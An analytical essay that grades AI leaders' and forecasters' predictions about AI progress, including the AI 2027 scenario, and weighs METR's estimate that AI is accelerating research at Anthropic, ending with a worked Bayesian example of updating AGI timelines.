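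| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI will probably be "smarter than any single human" | 2025 | AI beat most people at many tasks but not at others | Too fast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce | 2025 | Programmers took up agents, but few other workers did | Partly right |
| Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI | 2025 | AI will be capable of causing a very serious incident | 2025 | No such incident, and no agreement about the capability | Unclear |
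| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Perhaps half of Anthropic's code in October 2025 | Too fast by about 6 months |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents | October 2026 | AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies | Probably on time |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | September 2025 | AI will work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Over 8 hours at 50% success by February 2026, about 3 hours at 80% in May | On time at 50% success |

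None of the eight events clearly came sooner than predicted. But bold claims are overrepresented in both collections. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will be impressive. An engineer who privately expected an uneventful 2025 would not appear in either collection, so the table is weak evidence about insiders in general.

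A simple count of hits and misses also leaves out a lot. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions. The one hit was a forecast of Olympiad gold by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an outsider, and the four misses were by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei. The ledger treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that comes true five years late. It also judged Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, although the sentence it quotes was about how well software would read scans.

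Three more predictions have deadlines at the end of December 2026. Musk said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive that year or "next year for sure". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected AI that could act for unlimited periods. Neither has happened. OpenAI expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries", and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI settled a Millennium problem in September 2026, more than a year before OpenAI expected significant discoveries.

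### What did Amodei predict?

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, and a later columnist in The Information both took him to mean all code produced anywhere. A more generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code.

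The prediction was wrong under either interpretation. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many teams there. Across the company, AI was probably writing closer to half of the code engineers added to shared projects.

Amodei was wrong at first, but his forecast soon came true, at least for the heaviest users. In December 2025 the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that Claude had written all the code he had submitted in the past month. Daring Fireball had planned to revisit the forecast after a year, expecting it to look laughable. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly because his remarks were "too facile". Nobody has a good measurement of how much of the world's code AI writes.

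The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using AI to produce another 900 lines a day of tests and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the engineers still write the same 100 lines by hand. This is roughly why jessicata graded the prediction false "in the relevant sense" without counting any lines.

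Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) accuses Amodei of making the same six-month prediction in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. That is only partly fair, because by January he was talking about AI doing most or all of a software engineer's job in six to twelve months, which is much harder than writing lines of code. But a listener who heard "six months" three times could reasonably have felt misled, and Amodei has done little to explain how the predictions differ.

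### Agents, cars and superintelligence

Altman's prediction is hard to grade because he hedged it. He wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Some agents were at work, since Claude Code was already bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But general assistants that could book a trip or fill in a spreadsheet struggled to find users, and there is little sign that agents changed the output of many companies in 2025.

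Musk's record is worse. In 2019 he predicted that Teslas would be fully autonomous by 2020. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in a small part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front seat to watch for trouble. Google's sister company Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so the technology was possible by Musk's date. He was wrong about his own company's product, even though he had more private information about it than almost anyone.

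His dates for AGI have also kept moving. According to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, he predicted AGI by 2025 in December 2023, and by 2026 in November 2024. Both forecasts put AGI about two years away, and an outsider can learn very little from a forecaster who always gives the same short wait. Hassabis's forecasts are more informative because his predicted wait shrank by more than the time that had passed between them.

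Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has instead kept the same date. At the end of 2011 he said he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a skewed distribution with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, which again points to 2028. It is too early to score his forecast, although his most likely year has passed.

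Legg's forecast is still more impressive than most in the table. In 2016 AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence decades later than he did, and by 2023 their median date had moved toward his. He settled on his forecast around the time DeepMind was starting up, so he can't have based it on results he later saw there. But hundreds of people have published dates for AGI, and some were bound to look good by 2026. I. J. Good was also a serious thinker who made a considered forecast, but his date of 1994 passed without AGI.

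### Todd's comparison of groups

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, which covered 18 months of progress, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

The ranking of the first three groups is well supported because the panelists in LEAP answered identical questions with numbers and deadlines. Company leaders make their predictions in interviews and essays, where they choose the subject, the wording and how much to hedge, so comparing them with the panel involves a lot of judgment. Still, the leaders clearly seem to have expected more progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about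 superintelligence.

The top of Todd's range, 18 months, is also as long as the period he studied, so it may reflect the length of that period more than the leaders' accuracy. Suppose a company leader said in April 2025 that five things would happen within six months, and they actually take 6, 12, 18, 36 and 60 months. By October 2026, three have happened, all within 6 to 18 months. The other two look like ordinary delays, and nobody can yet tell how long those delays will be. Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule, but Musk's forecast about cars took more than three times as long as he had allowed.

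Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that the leaders were nearly right helps his case. He does report his own errors. For example, he forecast that AI would score 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, but by his account it had reached 53% a year earlier. That figure is well above the 33% that GPT-5.2 scored. But in most of the errors he admits, he underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is easy for someone who warns about AGI to admit.

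The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is also too strong for 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Their only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI to fix real software bugs, expecting 88% when the score was 81%.

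### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

A scenario gives graders much more to check than a remark in an interview. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, but his four co-authors included a top-ranked independent forecaster and a blogger, so the scenario is only partly an insider's forecast.

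In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario implied.

OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how the multiplier works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the multiplier is roughly one third. For a benchmark, a grader can compare gains instead of times. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain of 2.5 points by the predicted 13 gives a multiplier of 0.19.

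Other predictions did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On METR's time horizon at 80% success, the multiplier was either 1.04 or 0.66. The 1.04 comes from comparing actual results with a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, and the 0.66 from comparing them with the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

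The overall figure for the scenario depends on the averaging method. Averages across categories came to between 58% and 66%. The mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The figures for individual predictions are higher mainly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace.

As an invented example, suppose the seven computing predictions each score 0.9, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, each score 0.6. Averaging the 15 predictions gives (7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6)/15, or 0.74. Averaging the five categories gives (0.9 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.66. Computing power gets almost half of the weight in the first average and a fifth in the second. The project's authors prefer the second because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. That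 is a sensible reason, and it counts in their favor that the average they prefer also gives the lower score.

A critic at Second Thoughts objects that even 65% is too high. The authors themselves estimate that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted, and the whole second half of the story depends on this speed-up. The critic thinks the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centers, though revenue, at 80%, is harder to dismiss.

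The authors reply that they had overestimated how useful AI was to researchers at the beginning of 2025. A low multiplier can therefore mean that AI started from a lower point than the scenario assumed, even if it has since improved at the expected speed. This makes 17% a misleading measure of speed. AI's usefulness to researchers, the most important measure, was still behind the scenario's schedule.

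Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% for their projections. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out the mid-2025 benchmarks, including the very low result for SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing power. Leaving out dates more than a year old is reasonable, but it means the rise from 65% to 75% does not show that progress sped up by that much.

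An outside check gives a similar figure. Johannes Haus, a consultant, divided the scenario into 66 testable claims and until recently estimated that events were moving at about 70% of its pace, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The biggest errors were about society and politics. In the scenario, China's government has combined its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, and OpenBrain can protect itself against professional criminals. Lifland and his co-authors concede that neither seems to have happened. Their worst score was for their prediction of how much the public would be thinking about AI.

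In the scenario, the rapid phase starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 33 months after publication. Dividing these figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if the multiplier stays constant. The authors expected slower growth in computing power, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

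A multiplier below 1 also counts less against the authors' forecasts because they chose 2027 as the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, so his forecast would have been too late if events had kept pace with the story.

The authors moved their dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved so quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, his median was November 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had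 expected 2032, noted that the authors had been moving toward 2032 before they reversed.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario covers a longer period, and he wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong.

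| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Someone else might have divided the story into different claims, and a vague claim such as "the hype is building" counts as much as a precise one. Some of the claims were precise: Kokotajlo expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ to train Grok-2 that year. He also expected chatbots to earn enough by 2023 to pay back their training costs within a year or so.

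Kokotajlo's errors went both ways, though he has a reputation for early dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he predicted two events too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He was too early in expecting new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024 and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps.

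In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. Kokotajlo said he had started with existing technology, asked what the obvious next step was, and then asked again, which took him from text prediction to chatbots and agents. He also thought he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The method required no secret information, and Kokotajlo had not yet worked at OpenAI when he made the predictions.

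Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, made similar forecasts in 2024, after leaving the company. *How did Leo do?* finds that his forecasts about AI's abilities and data center spending are on track. His clearest miss was on AI revenue. He expected it to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the best figure that spring was about $60 billion. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was too low. It projected that its leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Both lead authors had worked at OpenAI, but what they learned there did not lead them to the same revenue forecast.

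### Knowing more or always predicting early?

Suppose outsiders expect a group of milestones to take ten years, and Ben, who has no special knowledge, always halves their estimates. If the milestones take five years, he will look well informed. If they take twenty, he will be 15 years off. An informed forecaster would have predicted less than ten years in the first case and more than ten in the second, so we can't distinguish the two forecasters using the first case alone. Nearly all the recent predictions by AI company leaders come from a period like the first case, when milestones arrived sooner than outsiders expected.

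Simon, Newell and Minsky ran some of the best AI laboratories of their day, and they expected too much in the decades when progress was slow. Musk did the same with self-driving cars. Today's AI companies employ different people working on a different technology, so this is only moderate evidence that their leaders would also be too optimistic in a slowdown. But the table includes no insider who correctly predicted that something would take longer than outsiders thought.

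Specific predictions can help even in a period of fast progress, as long as public information would have given a different answer. Schrittwieser's forecast of an eight-hour workday by mid-2026 doesn't meet this condition, because the public trend gave about the same date. In August 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours at 50% success, so it needed a little under two more doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, the range that METR's published results suggested, AI would reach eight hours between March and September 2026.

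Hassabis's forecast that AI would master Go by about 2016 is the clearest case of useful private knowledge. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was specific and came from people with access to unreleased models, but it was much too cautious. Companies therefore don't always predict early dates, even when a bolder claim would have been good for business.

On this evidence, insiders' success since 2024 comes more from expecting fast progress in general than from private information. Some of them may have good reasons for expecting it, as Kokotajlo did in 2021, but outsiders could have had the same reasons. The exceptions are predictions about projects the forecasters were running themselves, usually made within a year or so of the result.

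Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is a better test than Amodei's remark about code, because it is in writing and has a list of conditions. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected such a system in late 2026 or early 2027. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every computer interface that a remote worker uses, and work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official date, and gives reasons to doubt that date. By December 2026 AI had arguably met the Nobel standard in mathematics, but not in most disciplines. It should be possible to grade the forecast by the middle of 2027.

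## What does evidence from inside the companies add to insiders' opinions?

Many insiders expect AGI soon partly because AI already helps them build better AI. If it helps a lot, progress will be faster than past trends suggest, and staff at AI companies should notice first. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published an estimate of the speedup based on Anthropic's internal records as well as interviews. The estimate led the AI Futures Project, which had given insiders' opinions little weight, to move its forecast dates earlier by a year or more. Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

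### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, so the AI tasks should have been no easier on average than the others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that AI made the tasks take about 20% longer, but the programmers thought it had cut the time by about 20%.

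Some of the participants had little practice with AI, and the tools have improved greatly since. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, METR reported a follow-up in February 2026 in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kwa reports that this reluctance has since made such a trial impossible, so the growth in the speed-up has ruled out the best method of measuring it.

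METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's example from METR is a program that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

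Respondents also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the trial found a slowdown. The trial studied different people doing different work, so the respondents could be right, but its result is a good reason to doubt them.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites surveys in which their estimate of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to spring 2026. An earlier survey of the company's heaviest AI users gave a median of 2 times and a mean above 3, according to LessWrong user wunan. By October 2026, the staff estimate was 12 times for the most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this number came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR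 treated it as very loose evidence.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, gives one literal reading of a fourfold gain, under which Anthropic would lose nothing by giving up AI if each technical employee instead did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited one as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey showed little either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

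In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added 8 times as many lines of code per person each day as in 2021–2024. Lines of code can be counted without asking people how productive they feel, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Kwa used the code figure to estimate how much more productive AI makes researchers. His simplest calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that multiplying their code output by M multiplies their total output by the square root of M. Eight times as much code would then make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. But AI tends to write longer code for the same job, perhaps 1.83 times as long in METR's 2025 trial. A correction of that size reduces the gain to about 2 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though some colleagues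 at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide. Kwa uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. By that rule, if researchers are 2.8 times as productive, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. So a company could produce eight times as much code while its research goes less than twice as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI's effect on its overall progress as "well short of" a doubling.

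### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work and interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

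The published evidence centers on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
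| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this rate. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out METR's choices about which models to include and how to scale the difficulty of tasks. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well.

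METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. None of them described AI running the whole process. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

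METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI's effect on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

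In this case, the public statement made progress look slightly slower than the private evidence did, which counts against the theory that AI companies always exaggerate their progress. A company has some reason to report a number just below a safety threshold, because crossing the threshold can bring extra obligations.

### How METR's figure changed a forecast

The AI Futures Project explains why it changes its forecasts, so readers can see how much each kind of evidence counted. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates forward, after pushing them back during 2025, and they relied mainly on public evidence. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had assumed an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, and he reduced this to one year. At one doubling every four months, that change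 alone makes the date about six months earlier. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors also mentioned that some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They gave this evidence little weight because many other researchers expected automation later.

By August they were using estimates of coding speed-up directly. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that AI could replace programmers once the speed-up reached 20. The gain would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028.

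The result depends heavily on how much one trusts self-reports. The wait is nine months using the staff's own figure of 4 times and the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from the surveys. It is more than three and a half years using the low end of METR's February result (1.04 times) and Kokotajlo's doubling time.

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before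 2028, which is a higher standard than AGI.

The first step in the estimate was to separate AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace from everything else. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). The result is sensitive to both inputs. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.2 times if the overall pace were 1.3 times, and 2.4 times if it were 3 times. If AI accounts for only half of a doubling, its contribution is 1.4 times.

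Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a modest overall speedup implies that researchers are working much faster. Capabilities improve through better methods and larger training runs. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If training compute grows no faster, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the likely factor at 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's numbers.

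Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' labor matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easiest improvements go first and later ones take more work. For researchers to work ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about nine-tenths of their present work, which would leave little more to automate.

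Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls, which is mildly reassuring, but the polls are poor evidence and she calls her figure very uncertain. Replacing her simpler assumption with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers the range before the final adjustment to about 3.5 to 7.4.

Lifland and his co-authors then extended several trends to the point where AI could replace researchers.

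| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving itself, by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
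| Keep only the project's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most start from Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so one mistake there could move several dates together. Davidson also assumes in his model that better software alone can keep AI improving faster and faster. That assumption could fail if new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this would slow progress. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

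The last method in the table needs the most care. The project's model simulates many futures under different assumptions. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and his co-authors looked only at what happened next in the simulations that did reach 1.7. These are the fastest runs, so they also reach the next milestone early. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the dates later.

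Keeping only those runs treats the 1.7 as certain. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure like this if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the probability of a real speed-up would rise only to 20%. That is probably too low, since the 4% came from a model that its makers now think was wrong. But they tried several explanations for the error without reaching a firm conclusion, and a model that has just failed badly is a weak basis for a date as precise as February 2027. In their final forecasts they claim only that 2027 is likely, which is easier to defend.

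### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some critics think Anthropic made one large advance rather than permanently speeding up. Its Mythos model scored far above its predecessors, and the public models alone fit a single jump fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Anthropic may have both made a jump and sped up. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend, the later slope was still 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one, which is below METR's 1.9 but still a substantial acceleration.

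A different objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores also started rising about twice as fast that year, when it began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount about a year later, so Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training later. This would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. If 1.4 is the right figure and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.3.

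A second company, OpenAI, also seems to be speeding up. Its chief scientist published a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in that curve over the past year or so. Reasoning training can't explain the acceleration because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes. But larger training runs would also lower the loss, so the curve doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR saw separate data on pretraining and later training at Anthropic, which might settle the question, but its public report gives no acceleration figure for either stage.

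Companies can also raise benchmark scores by training on similar tasks, but this would explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had done more of it since October 2025 than before. METR considered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, which would make the acceleration look too large. METR's overall judgment also drew on internal measures besides benchmarks. But all of this evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at choosing which experiment to run.

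The objection that outsiders can't see the evidence is harder to answer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

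There are good reasons to think METR reported honestly. It controlled its own conclusions, it could reveal where a redaction mattered, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected much acceleration. It also disclosed facts that count against it: one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access to companies in future by criticizing redactions. But honest researchers can misread data, and outsiders normally catch such mistakes by redoing the analysis. Outsiders can reanalyze the published chart, as dprkay did, but not the evidence METR relied on most.

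Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its progress by at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had also told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a statement that could expose it to lawsuits if misleading. Much of the news was already public, but many outsiders took it seriously only after METR had examined the records. On this question, insiders had a more accurate picture than most outsiders.

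### How much computing power did Claude models use?

Insiders also knew how much computation Anthropic had used to train its models, which public estimates had typically overstated. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic colleague clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

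This suggests that better methods contributed more to past progress than outsiders thought. Suppose matching a new model with old methods would take 1,000 times the computing power used for an earlier one. If outsiders think the new model's developers used 100 times as much, they will credit better methods with the remaining factor of 10. If the developers really used 20 times as much, better methods contributed a factor of 50. Kaplan likewise concludes that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

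The disclosure also makes METR's estimate a little easier to believe. In Cotra's calculation, if methods and computing power had contributed equally to progress, methods had to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods had contributed four times as much as computing power, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast. The required speed-up in researchers' labor would then be about 5 times instead of 9, before her last adjustment.

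Outsiders had used these models for months without learning how little computing power most of them had needed, so insiders can have a real advantage in forecasting even when they release their models quickly. Kaplan's figures are also evidence against forecasts that AI progress will slow as soon as companies can no longer afford much larger training runs. But the figures don't show how long researchers, or AI, can keep finding better methods at the recent rate.

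## How far should these signals move an estimate of when AGI arrives?

An insider's forecast should usually move an estimate a little, and verified evidence from inside a company should move it more. The size of the change depends on how likely the signal would have been if AGI were still far away. That probability is partly a matter of judgment, because AGI will arrive only once. Estimating it still makes some common mistakes easier to spot, such as counting the same evidence more than once.

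### From a signal to a probability

Suppose Ana gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and then hears an insider predict it by that date. She can revise her estimate in four steps. (All the percentages are illustrative.)

1. She divides 30% by the remaining 70% to get the odds, 0.43.
2. She estimates how likely the insider would be to make this forecast if AGI does arrive by 2030, and how likely if it doesn't. She settles on 90% and 60%.
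3. She divides 90% by 60%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5.
4. She multiplies the odds by the ratio to get 0.64, and turns that back into a probability: 0.64/1.64, or 39%.

The result depends mostly on the 60%. Ana chose a high figure because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies, and many of them would predict that AGI is close even if it were decades away. Her new estimate would be 31% if she had chosen 85%, and 56% if she had chosen 30%. People who argue about whether to listen to insiders are mostly disagreeing about this number.

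| Signal | Chance of the signal if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance of the signal if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Ana's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider predicts AGI by 2030 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Insider predicts AGI after 2030 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
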